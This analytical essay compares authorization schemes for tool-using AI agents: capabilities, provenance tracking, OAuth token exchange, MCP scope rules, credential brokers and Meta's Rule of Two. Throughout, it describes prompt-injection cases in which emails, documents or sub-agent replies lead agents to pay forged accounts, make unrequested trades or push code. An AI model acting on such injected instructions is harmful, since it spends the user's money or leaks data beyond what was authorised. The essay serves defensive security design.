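*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes the best case for capabilities. Most systems use access-control lists, which record who may use each file or account. A program names the file or account it wants, and the system checks whether the program, or the person running it, is on the list. That name can come from anyone. In a capability system, the program instead uses a reference that both identifies the target and includes the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". If every target reaches the deputy with its own right attached, the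 deputy can't apply somebody else's right to it by mistake.

An unforgeable token isn't enough to get this property. Miller and colleagues compare such tokens to keys. Someone who tries every key on the ring may open a door they shouldn't, even though nobody forged a key. An agent with tokens for mail, storage and payments is in a similar position if its software attaches whichever token fits the call. It can end up using authority granted by the company on something named in a stranger's email.

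Access lists also usually identify people, so any program a person starts can reach everything that person can. Capability systems treat each running program as a separate holder of authority, so a company could give one run of its assistant access to one invoice and the next run access to another.

| | Access-control list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler: debugging output | The user types a file name, and the system checks whether the compiler may write there | The user hands over a reference to a file that the user can already write to |
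| Compiler: statistics | The compiler relies on a license for the whole directory | The compiler holds a reference to STAT alone |
| Invoice assistant: reading | A token opens any message or file in the account | The clerk passes references to one invoice, its purchase order and its approval |
| Invoice assistant: paying | A token pays whatever account number the assistant supplies | A reference pays one supplier one amount, once |
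| A stranger supplies a name or number | The compiler overwrites BILL; the assistant may pay a forged account | The name or number is only text and gives no access |

The last row shows why capabilities appeal to people who build agents. A stranger can put any account number in an email, but under capabilities the number alone doesn't give anyone the right to pay that account. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes using capabilities to authorise what an agent does while it runs, and others have made similar proposals.

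An owner can take back a capability granted through an intermediary, which is how Miller and colleagues answer the old objection that capabilities can't be revoked. The owner hands over a reference to a small program that forwards requests to the object, rather than a reference to the object itself, and tells the program to stop forwarding when access should end. The clerk could use this method to cut off an assistant and any other agent to which the assistant had passed the reference.

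It is harder to say who would create all these references. If the clerk approves invoices one at a time, each approval could produce one. But much of the assistant's value comes from finding invoices in an unsorted mailbox, which requires access to messages before anyone knows what they contain.

### When the deputy is a language model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three ways agents differ from the operating-system case. First, an agent's decisions come from a model, so they depend on the wording of whatever it has read and may change from one run to the next. Second, the chain of authority can run through a person, the company operating the agent, several sub-agents and outside services, whereas Hardy's ran through a user, a compiler and an operating system on one machine. Third, the attacker's request arrives inside an email or a document, so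 the attacker may never call the agent.

In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service allows the payment.

Another difference makes the classic definition awkward to apply. Tymshare's user had no right to change the billing file, whereas a clerk who asks an assistant to pay invoices is usually allowed to pay them. If U is the clerk, Gallo's condition 1 fails and there is no confused deputy, even if the assistant sends money to a forged account. The conditions fit only if U is the author of the email, who has no privileges at the company and whose "request" is text that the assistant was supposed to treat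 as information.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower reading, counting a case as a confused deputy only when the authenticated user lacks a right that the agent has. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to the personnel database to answer. The paper has a separate category, indirect prompt injection, for cases where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

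The labels matter because the same defence doesn't work for both. A company can fix the salary case by making the agent act with the permissions of the person asking. That wouldn't stop the agent from paying the forged invoice, because the clerk is allowed to pay invoices. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak either, because Copilot searched only what the employee was allowed to see.

The forged invoice also exposes a problem in Siu and colleagues' framework. In one of their examples, an agent ordering groceries finds text in a recipe telling it which payment card to use. They call this a violation even though buying the groceries serves the task. But their formal condition accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it allows the case they call a violation. It would also allow the agent to pay an invoice with a false account number,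 because paying the invoice is the task and invoices are supposed to specify where to send the money.

### What capabilities cannot stop

Capabilities don't depend on what an agent believes about the text it reads, but they prevent only some confused-deputy attacks, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016).

One formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks uses a small programming language in which each memory location has an owner and each piece of code runs with a maximum level of authority. An attacker supplies one piece of the code and wants to change certain protected locations. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for each of those locations, either the attacker can't affect the final value or the attacker could have written that value directly. The definition depends only on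 results, so it applies whatever mechanism a system uses.

Capabilities pass the test on Hardy's compiler. To make the compiler overwrite the billing file, the attacker has to give it a reference to that file, and an attacker who isn't allowed to write there can't obtain one. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation. They then give three examples of implicit designation, where the deputy already has a reference to the protected location and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it:

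- The deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location. This resembles a web server that passes a visitor's text into a database.
- The deputy writes one of two fixed values, and a setting that the attacker controls determines which.
- A place the attacker can write to already contains a reference to something protected, perhaps left there by mistake, and the deputy follows it.

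Capabilities stop none of these. Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities stop every attack provided that neither the deputy's code nor the starting contents of memory contain a reference to anything protected that the attacker wants to change. They acknowledge that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Someone who favours capabilities could object that a program that copies a visitor's text into a database isn't "confused", because it isn't mixing up two authorities. Gallo's refined definition might also exclude the case because the visitor didn't choose the target. Miller and colleagues wrote that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee an unconfused deputy, and made their firm claim only about attackers who name a resource they shouldn't reach. A post in *Confused deputy*, a discussion on a capability researchers' mailing list,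 describes deputies that use capabilities for all designation as safe, but concedes that many normal deputies don't meet this condition. It adds that most of those are probably safe in practice, though its argument can't prove this.

That reassurance seems much weaker for agents. A conventional program has a limited number of places where outside data can change what it does, and a programmer can inspect them. A language model processes the task and the stranger's email together, and any sentence might affect any later choice. Suppose the assistant holds references for forty approved payments. A malicious email can't add another, but it might lead the assistant to pay one early, pay one that the clerk has put on hold, or skip one. If a reference doesn't fix the amount, the email might influence that too.

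Leaks have the same structure. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives agents capabilities tied to a purpose and reports that narrowing them provably contains several kinds of attack, including sending data to an unauthorised outside destination. It also proves that if an agent may send to a destination and outsiders can observe what arrives there, no capability monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak. An assistant allowed to reply to a supplier can therefore still include information the supplier should not see. The paper concludes that capabilities need to be combined with checks on content.

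So the object view has a good but modest case. Capabilities limit the damage an agent's bad choices can do, but they don't stop the agent from being confused or make its choices trustworthy. The limit is low only if the agent holds few references and each one allows little. A manipulated assistant whose only reference lets it pay one supplier one amount can do hardly anything beyond paying at the wrong time or failing to pay, but one with a reference to the whole bank account is about as dangerous as an assistant with an ordinary payments token.

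### Checking where a request came from

Rajani and colleagues instead track provenance, meaning who has influenced each value. Their system labels every value with the least trusted principal whose data went into it. Before writing to a protected location, it checks the label and refuses the write if the attacker could have influenced the value. A version with less overhead tracks only direct copying. The full version also tracks influence through decisions, as when the attacker's setting determines which of two values the deputy writes. They proved that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, with no restrictions on the program.

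Full tracking prevents attacks partly by refusing harmless work. Five of the paper's ten examples contain an attack, and the rest are harmless. Ordinary access control stops none of the attacks. Capabilities stop the two versions of the compiler attack but don't guarantee protection against the other three. Full tracking stops all five attacks, but it also blocks two of the harmless programs.

An agent would probably fare worse. Once the assistant has opened a supplier's email, anything it does afterwards might reflect that email, so a strict tracker would block honest payments along with forged ones. Rajani and colleagues had met a small version of this problem, because a customer's program legitimately affects the customer's bill. They allow a trusted part of the program to be exempt from the rule, which they call endorsement. Somebody then has to decide which influences are acceptable,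 and for an invoice the acceptable ones include the amount and often the account number. (Several recent systems track untrusted data through agents more selectively.)

Gallo tracks authority instead of data. Two uses of one token can look identical but have different causes. The clerk's instruction leads to one payment and a stranger's email to another, but the token, the operation and the bank account are the same. Gallo proves that any rule based only on the token and the action must treat the two payments alike. To tell them apart, a system needs information about what led to each request. External IDs and the browser's header both supply such information, but only about one step.

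Gallo proposes carrying it through the whole chain. When a person makes a request, they select some of their privileges, and these form the starting set C₀. Each later step i has its own set Cᵢ, which can stay the same or shrink but never grow:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Each step must also come with proof that it follows from the step before. A service performs an action only if the privilege for it is still in the last set, and therefore was also in C₀. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains an instruction to delete files. C₀ contains only the privilege to summarise that document. The agent may have another token that allows deletion, but using it here would not be a valid continuation of the user's request. Gallo agrees that capabilities already rule out the classic single-step case and presents continuity as an extension to longer chains.

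The conclusion that a confused deputy is impossible follows in a few lines from the assumption that privilege sets can only shrink, since a privilege missing at the start is then missing at the end. Getting real systems to satisfy the assumptions is harder, and Gallo leaves much of that open. The paper assumes that nobody can forge the proof linking one step to the next, but doesn't specify how to build it. It covers only linear chains, while agents often split a task and merge the results. It leaves open what should happen to a chain already under way when someone revokes access. Since "pay" in one service may correspond to several operations in another, each boundary also needs a translation, and an overly broad one lets extra authority through without breaking the rule that sets can only shrink.

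For agents, the most serious gap concerns where a chain begins. Programs need to do some things on their own authority, as the compiler did with its statistics, so Gallo allows a program to start a new chain from its own privileges. If an email manipulates an agent into making a payment, the agent could treat the payment as its own idea and start a new chain for it. Gallo identifies this problem and leaves it to future work. Solving it requires knowing which text caused an action. Siu and colleagues' framework assumes an ideal function that can determine this, and they say that real defences can only approximate it.

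It also isn't obvious who belongs in the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the intersection of the authority of everyone who delegated to it. This works well for the salary question, because the employee has no right to the data, so the intersection excludes it. But it doesn't stop payment of the forged invoice, because the clerk and the assistant can both make payments. Adding the sender of the email to the chain would block that payment, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice, since suppliers have no authority over the company's money either.

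Continuity therefore protects the company only to the extent that C₀ is narrow. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay a particular supplier the amount on the purchase order, using the account already on file, then a payment to a forged account is outside C₀ and fails. But if the clerk asks it to pay whatever invoices have come in, and C₀ contains a general privilege to make payments, then a payment to the forged account is a valid continuation of that request.

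## OAuth delegation chains and the case for narrower tokens

Few companies can rebuild their mail and payment services around capabilities, so in practice an agent starts with whatever privileges its OAuth tokens allow. People who favour narrower tokens accept this and try to limit what each token permits. Ideally, a token would work for only one program, at one service, for one task, and would expire after a few minutes. Any token derived from it for another agent would allow even less.

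### How an agent gets a token

Before OAuth, a person who wanted one web service to use another on their behalf often had to give it their password. The service could then do anything the person could, and it had to store the password, which a thief might steal. The person could revoke the service's access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that had it.

An early OAuth draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner logs in to a server that the site trusts, and that server issues a token to the printing service, which never learns the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which became the standard, calls what an application receives "limited access".

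For the invoice assistant, getting access to the payment service takes five steps:

1. **Request.** The assistant's software opens the clerk's browser at the payment service's authorization server and lists the scopes it wants, such as "make payments". It also invents a random secret and sends a hash of it, which is a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the secret.
2. **Consent.** The clerk logs in, reads a screen describing the scopes, and approves. The server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
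3. **Tokens.** The assistant sends the server the code and the original secret. The server checks the secret against the hash, so that someone who intercepted the code can't use it, and returns an access token and often a refresh token.
4. **Call.** The assistant attaches the access token to each request it makes to the payment service.
5. **Renewal.** When the access token expires, the assistant uses the refresh token to get another.

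The clerk takes part only in the second step. Everything the assistant does afterwards, possibly for months, relies on the clerk's approval on that one screen. Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, so thieves could use the ones Drift had stored.

### Acting as the clerk, or for the clerk

Suppose the company now splits the work between an orchestrating agent, which takes the clerk's request and reads the mail, and a finance sub-agent, which makes the payments. The easiest way to connect them is to pass the clerk's token along. The token then identifies only the clerk, so the payment service's log can't show that an agent was involved. This is called impersonation, whereas under delegation the token identifies both the clerk and the agent acting for the clerk.

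*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in 2020, defines a request that can produce either an impersonation token or a delegation token. A program sends the authorization server a token for the person it wants to act for, and can add a token that identifies the program. The server issues a new token if its policy permits the exchange. Three fields, called claims, describe the relationship: "sub" identifies the person, "act" identifies the program now acting for that person, and "may_act" identifies a program that the server may allow to act for them.

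| Token | "sub" | "act" | "may_act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the clerk's login | Clerk | None | Orchestrating agent |
| Held by the orchestrating agent | Clerk | Orchestrating agent | Finance sub-agent |
| Sent by the finance sub-agent to the payment service | Clerk | Finance sub-agent, with the orchestrating agent nested inside | None |

In the first exchange, the orchestrating agent presents the clerk's login token with proof of its own identity. The server finds the agent's name under "may_act" and issues the token in the second row. The finance sub-agent then exchanges that token, with proof of its own identity, for the token in the third row, which the payment service receives.

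At each exchange, the program can request fewer scopes and the server can grant fewer than requested, but the standard doesn't require either. Under the standard, the receiving service must base its access decision on the main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. So the payment service can see that the orchestrating agent was involved, but it can't refuse the payment for that reason under the standard.

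### Limits on audience, detail and sender

Three further OAuth standards narrow what a token can do. RFC 8707 lets a program name the service it wants a token for, so that other services can reject the token. If an agent has several accounts, a token stolen from the mail service wouldn't work at the payment service. RFC 8707 doesn't limit what someone holding the token can do at the service it was meant for.

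RFC 9396 replaces a label like "make payments" with a structured description, which for a payment can include the amount, currency and payee's account. The consent screen can show these details and the payment service can enforce them. This is the closest OAuth comes to the capability that pays one supplier one amount. But the standard supplies only a common format, and each service has to define the fields it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that someone still has to turn an instruction such as "triage these tickets" into a list of permitted operations, objects and recipients. If the agent's own model writes the list, a malicious email might influence what it includes.

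RFC 9449 addresses token theft by having the program sign a small proof for every request with a private key it keeps. The proof covers the address and the type of operation. The service checks that the key matches the one recorded in the token, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. Whether this would have protected Drift's customers depends on where Drift kept the keys, since an attacker inside its systems might have copied them too, or made Drift's own software sign the requests.

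All three standards help most when someone outside the agent has its token. They help less when the agent itself is manipulated, because it still has the right key, calls the right service and can make any payment its token allows.

### Separate identities and checks at the resource

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards built on OAuth, has proposed "on-behalf-of" flows that use token exchange in this way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains the reason: if agents reuse people's tokens or share one broad key, nobody can tell afterwards who did what. According to figures it cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If those figures are even roughly right, most companies would gain more from giving each agent its own account than from any of the newer standards.

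OpenAI takes a similar view in its enterprise guide. When the clerk starts a job, the company creates a task token that identifies the clerk, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges it for short-lived tokens, each limited to a particular service and action, and the temporary authority ends when the task does. The guide also says the payment service, or a gateway in front of it, should independently check each consequential action, because "a runtime credential is not task authority". If the job turns out to need more access, the agent should stop and get a new grant.

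One of the IETF documents OpenAI cites is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and others. It treats an agent as a workload, the cloud engineering term for a running program, and the agent gets an identity only after checks on properties of its process, such as its software image and cloud account. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs this combination of standards in production. They say its main limit is that the checks establish which program is running but not what the model inside it will do next.

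None of this is a finished standard for agents. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it lapses after about six months unless someone renews it. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that the security section of the Kasselman draft still read "TODO Security". By August the draft had reached its fourth version, numbered 03, and OpenAI still listed it as an individual draft in progress.

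Two other drafts try to repair token exchange itself. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to describe the acting program across different kinds of token. Its first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 allows nested "act" claims but has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain. It proposes six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see. This draft dates from June and expires on 17 December 2026.

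The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on agent identity covering five areas, including authentication, authorization and controls on prompt injection. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards the same month. Otsuka and colleagues say the concept paper's direction is sound, but they found no guidance in it that a company could implement.

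### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Most agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. The agent's software contains an MCP client, and each set of tools sits behind an MCP server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's development kits a month. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) stresses that a typical deployment can involve several clients and services in different organisations, not just a user and an application.

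The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, is strictest about audience. A client must name the server a token is for, both when it sends the user to the consent screen and when it collects the token. The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it and must not pass the tokens it receives to other services. An MCP server that reads invoices therefore can't forward a user's token to the payment service, and needs a separate token to call that service.

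Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate over the web and use authorization "should" follow MCP's authorization rules, while programs on the same machine should take their credentials from their environment. The rules therefore don't cover credentials left on a developer's computer, like the one PocketOS's agent found.

The treatment of scopes is more mixed. A server should tell the client which scopes an operation needs, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't say, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain just the basics. When the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and lists the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new ones. If S is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and N is the set the server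 now demands, the next request is for:

S′ = S ∪ N

This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly, and the authorization server can still refuse or ask the user. But the set only grows, so after a long and varied job, an agent could have a token for everything it needed at any point. This is the reverse of Gallo's rule that privileges may only shrink along a chain.

Otsuka and colleagues also complain that an agent, once admitted to an MCP server, can use every tool there, and that nothing connects a tool call to the consent that justified it. They wrote before the July revision, which allows a server to require different scopes for different operations but doesn't oblige it to. Deployed servers seem to be well behind the specification anyway. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a May 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers. More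 than 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers the team tested had at least one flaw.

### The lost read-only limit

A delegation chain can be recorded accurately and still end in an unauthorised payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an invoice example in which a finance sub-agent made a payment because the orchestrating agent hadn't passed on the user's read-only limit. With token exchange, the payment service could have received a token correctly showing that the finance sub-agent was acting for the user after a handover from the orchestrating agent, but the payment would still have gone through.

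The limit disappeared because it existed only in the instructions, not in the sub-agent's credential. The paper's term for the general problem is authority drift, in which what an agent can do at the end of a chain becomes broader, or harder to trace, than what the user allowed at the start.

To preserve the limit, the company would have to put it in the orchestrating agent's token and make the sub-agent exchange that token for its own. The authorization server could then refuse to exchange a token that only allows reading mail for one that allows payments. The company would also have to deny the sub-agent any standing payment credential, or the sub-agent could skip the exchange. A shared finance agent that serves many clerks is likely to have such a credential because it is easier to set up.

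Newer token formats let an agent narrow a token by itself. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that a program can't narrow an ordinary OAuth token without going back to the authorization server. With a macaroon, the best known of the alternatives, it can. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a signature from the token's identifier. Each added restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature from the previous one:

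s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, caveatᵢ₊₁)

HMAC is a keyed hash that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. An agent passes on the caveats and only the latest signature. The recipient can add another caveat but can't remove one, because removing one would require an earlier signature. The service, which knows the key K, recomputes the whole sequence of signatures to check the latest one.

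This guarantees that authority doesn't grow, but not that it shrinks, because a careless or manipulated orchestrating agent can pass on its macaroon with no new caveat. A caveat also works only if the service that receives it understands it, and Okta says no major identity provider supports these formats natively.

Narrowing a sub-agent's token doesn't help when the sub-agent manipulates the agent above it. Okta describes a demonstration by Unit 42, a security research group, in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't requested. Okta presents this as a failure to narrow permissions between agents. But by its own account, the financial assistant made the trade with authority it was supposed to have, and a research agent with no permissions could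 have returned the same text.

### Scopes that no one can compare

An authorization server can enforce narrowing only if it can tell which of two scopes is narrower. Scope B is no broader than scope A if A allows every operation that B allows. This comparison can be simple within one service, and MCP directs servers to account for cases where a broad scope includes a narrower one.

Scopes from different services often can't be ranked by how much authority they grant. Neither "send mail" nor "make payments" includes the other, but the two may give an agent nearly the same authority if a colleague in accounts pays whatever an email from the company's address requests. Even the same label can cover different actions, because "write" might include deletion in one service and not in another. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a check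 that should reject a wider token can't run automatically.

A company could write its own translation table for the services it uses. That would probably work for a mailbox, a drive and one payment service, but someone would have to update the table whenever a vendor changed its scopes. A vendor's agent with a token from another company would need another table.

### Absent users and late revocation

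OAuth assumes that a person is at a browser when an application asks for access, and that the application then calls one service. An agent may need another permission when the user is away, and the program that needs it may be a sub-agent the user has never heard of. CIBA, another OpenID standard, lets an agent send its request to the identity provider, which asks the user to approve it on a phone, so no browser session has to be open. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep pace with agents that make many requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who see too many prompts start granting broad, lasting approval to make the prompts stop.

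Withdrawing access can also be slow, because many services check an access token by verifying its signature, without contacting the server that issued it. Such a token keeps working until it expires, even if the clerk has withdrawn consent. OpenAI's guide therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave its tokens valid at other services, as Context.ai's customers discovered, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

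Short token lifetimes limit the exposure after a revocation. If the server stops issuing new tokens as soon as access is revoked and every access token lasts at most ten minutes, the exposure ends within ten minutes. In a chain that crosses organisations, the revocation has to reach each company's server before that server's ten minutes can start. A program can also do a lot in ten minutes, as the bulk queries in the Klue thefts showed.

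A token's expiry time is a poor guide to whether its task is done. The token can outlast the task, leaving the agent with authority it no longer needs, or expire halfway through and force the agent to request another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests tying authority to the state of the task as well as to time, since a call that was appropriate at the first step may be wrong at the fiftieth.

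### Working out access from current relationships

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that the trouble comes from writing permissions into tokens in advance. In their system a central engine keeps a graph of who has delegated to whom, and a service consults it each time an agent wants something. An agent a may perform operation r on object o only if there is a human u for whom all of these hold:

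1. u may perform r on o under the company's ordinary rules.
2. An unbroken series of valid delegations leads from u to a.
3. a has an active session in a scope that covers o. (Here "scope" means an area of work, such as a department's projects.)

They call this compositional authorization because it adds conditions for agents to a company's existing access rules without changing what people can do. They prove that, under certain assumptions about those rules, the engine grants an agent access only if all three conditions hold. Revocation also becomes simpler, because deleting a delegation from the graph makes every agent that depended on it fail its next check.

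In Ibrahim and Li's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates document reading to one sub-agent and changes to the company's code to another. A malicious document contains an instruction for the reading agent to push code to production. Ibrahim and Li say the engine would block the push, because the planning agent delegated only document reading to that agent.

The theorem doesn't quite establish that. It requires that Alice have the permission and that a chain of delegations lead from her to the agent, but not that each delegation cover that permission. If Alice can edit the code and the reading agent has a session in the same area, all three conditions hold. The read-only limit has to come from a further condition on the delegation or a separate area of work. The framework allows both, but somebody has to add them, as somebody had to pass on "read-only" in the invoice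 example. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that the ordering of scopes remains specific to each domain.

The slowdown looks acceptable. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds on a laptop, with about 786,000 relationships in the graph. The mean was 2.2 times that of the same system without agents, so a minority of checks were much slower. It is harder to meet the requirement that every service consult the engine. A company can arrange that for its own document store, but probably not for an outside bank.

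Under Transaction Tokens, another IETF proposal, a server issues a short-lived signed token when a request enters a company's systems. The token records the user and the details of the transaction, and each internal service passes it on unchanged. If the token recorded the task as "summarise invoices", the payment service could detect that a payment didn't match, even if two agents had garbled the instructions. However, the proposal is meant for services that trust a common issuer, and the invoice assistant's mailbox, drive and payment service often belong to different companies.

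### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Another reply is that agents shouldn't hold tokens at all. A credential broker, or token vault, stores the real credentials and gives the agent a reference that is useless elsewhere. When the agent needs to make a call, the broker either makes it or issues a token for that call alone. The agent can't leak the stored credentials because it never has them. Such leaks do happen. An audit that Yu and colleagues cite found persistent, exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents. But a broker can become another Drift if someone breaks into it, and a basic broker will also carry out requests from an agent that has been manipulated.

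Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, try to fix this last weakness. They define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, and argue that ordinary tokens, sender-bound tokens and detailed authorization requests all leave it with the agent. Their protocol divides the work between the agent, the user and a "custodian" that stores the secrets:

1. The agent proposes an operation o, such as paying a certain supplier $840. The proposal also fixes who may carry it out, when it expires and how many times it may happen.
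2. The custodian creates a random value r that works only once and sends it with the proposal to the user's device.
3. The device displays the proposal. If the user approves, a security key or phone signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and the label marks what the signature is for. The same approval produces a key that the custodian needs to unlock the stored secret.
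4. The custodian recomputes β from the proposal it received and checks the signature. If they match, it unlocks the secret, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

If anyone changes the account number after the user approves, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. Someone who copies the custodian's storage can't read the secrets, because part of what unlocks them comes from the user's device. Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, secrecy while the secret is in the custodian's working memory, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time a person takes to decide.

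SUDP guarantees that the user approved the exact payment, but not that approving it was wise. A clerk who doesn't know the supplier's account number may approve a forged one, and the signature will still be valid. For routine work such as reading an inbox, the protocol allows a standing grant with unlimited uses. This is sensible, but it gives a manipulated agent back much of the repeated access that the protocol was designed to remove, even though the agent never sees the secret.

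### What *Delegation Without Trust* tested

Dantuluri and Sundi argue that even an attacker who completely controls the model's output should be unable to exceed the agent's delegated authority. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements, including authority that narrows at every handover, tokens bound to one program, quick revocation, and access decisions that the model doesn't make. By their assessment, none of the nine existing standards and token formats they compared meets all eight.

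| System | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | No built-in protection against any of the four threats |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | The same |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens, none against the rest |
| Their own broker | Attacked it in simulation | Blocked all four threats |

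The findings about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are believable and not very surprising. These are toolkits for building agents, and Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of them is presented as an authorization system. They cite a separate audit in which Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. Dantuluri and Sundi's rating of MCP is less reliable, because they assess the protocol twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the two assessments are inconsistent on key rotation, revocation and audit.

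The broker is about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each handover, binds the token to the receiving agent, and checks every tool call. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed along one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

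The figure of 1.5 mostly follows from the design. The broker allows a sub-agent only its assigned task, so the average number of reachable actions is the average size of the tasks in the simulation. An agent that had to search a real mailbox would need far more. The test does show that the reachable set needn't grow with the company's systems, provided someone can write down each task's permissions. In the simulation, these were already written. The broker also failed when an attacker could present the victim agent's identity along with its token. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the design assumes an attacker can't do this.

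Their claim to block confused deputies needs a similar qualification. They define a confused deputy as an agent that uses its legitimate authority to serve an attacker's goal. The broker can refuse a payment when the sub-agent's task is to read invoices but, like Gallo's scheme, it can't stop a payment to a forged account when the task is simply to pay invoices. The researchers tested the broker without a live model and didn't connect it to any of the frameworks. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and haven't released the broker's code for others to attack.

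## The case for limiting which powers may be combined

A company could give its invoice assistant one token that only reads the drive and another that only sends mail. Each token might be as narrow as the job allows, yet together they let the assistant mail the drive's contents to a stranger, and a service that checks each request separately would approve both steps. On this view, limits should apply to combinations of powers, or to the movement of data from one power to another. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, makes a similar point about computer commands, where a harmless request to list some files can prepare for one that deletes them.

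### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", put the view as a warning to people who connect tools to agents. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
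- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

EchoLeak depended on all three. Willison lists more than a dozen other products in which researchers found the same weakness, and says the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is some evidence that removing one element is enough, though he doesn't trace how each product fared afterwards. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He advises people who mix tools from different sources to avoid combining all three elements.

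The invoice assistant has the whole trifecta through its mailbox alone, which holds private correspondence, receives strangers' messages and can send replies. Separating the mailbox, drive and payment service from each other therefore wouldn't remove the danger.

The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't obviously cover a payment to a forged account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to other harms. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it can [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. A payment changes state, so it falls under [C]. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must have supervision, through either a person or some other reliable check.

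Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant, and they carry over to invoices fairly directly:

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Reads mail only from suppliers on a list |
| [B] Sensitive access | Works without private data, as in a test environment | Can't reach the company's money, so it can't do the job |
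| [C] Unsupervised effects | Writes only to trusted recipients, or has a person check each draft | Pays only accounts already on file, or has a person check each payment |

Removing the first property would fail if someone took over a real supplier's mailbox. The option in the last row looks like the practical choice, and the assistant could still read everything it reads now.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without private access, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But Meta warns that people may approve a request without reading it, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS deletion was one such mistake and involved no attacker.

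### How CaMeL checks the flow of data

Much useful work needs all three powers, so a ban on combining them would prevent that work. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep all three and restricts what data may pass between them.

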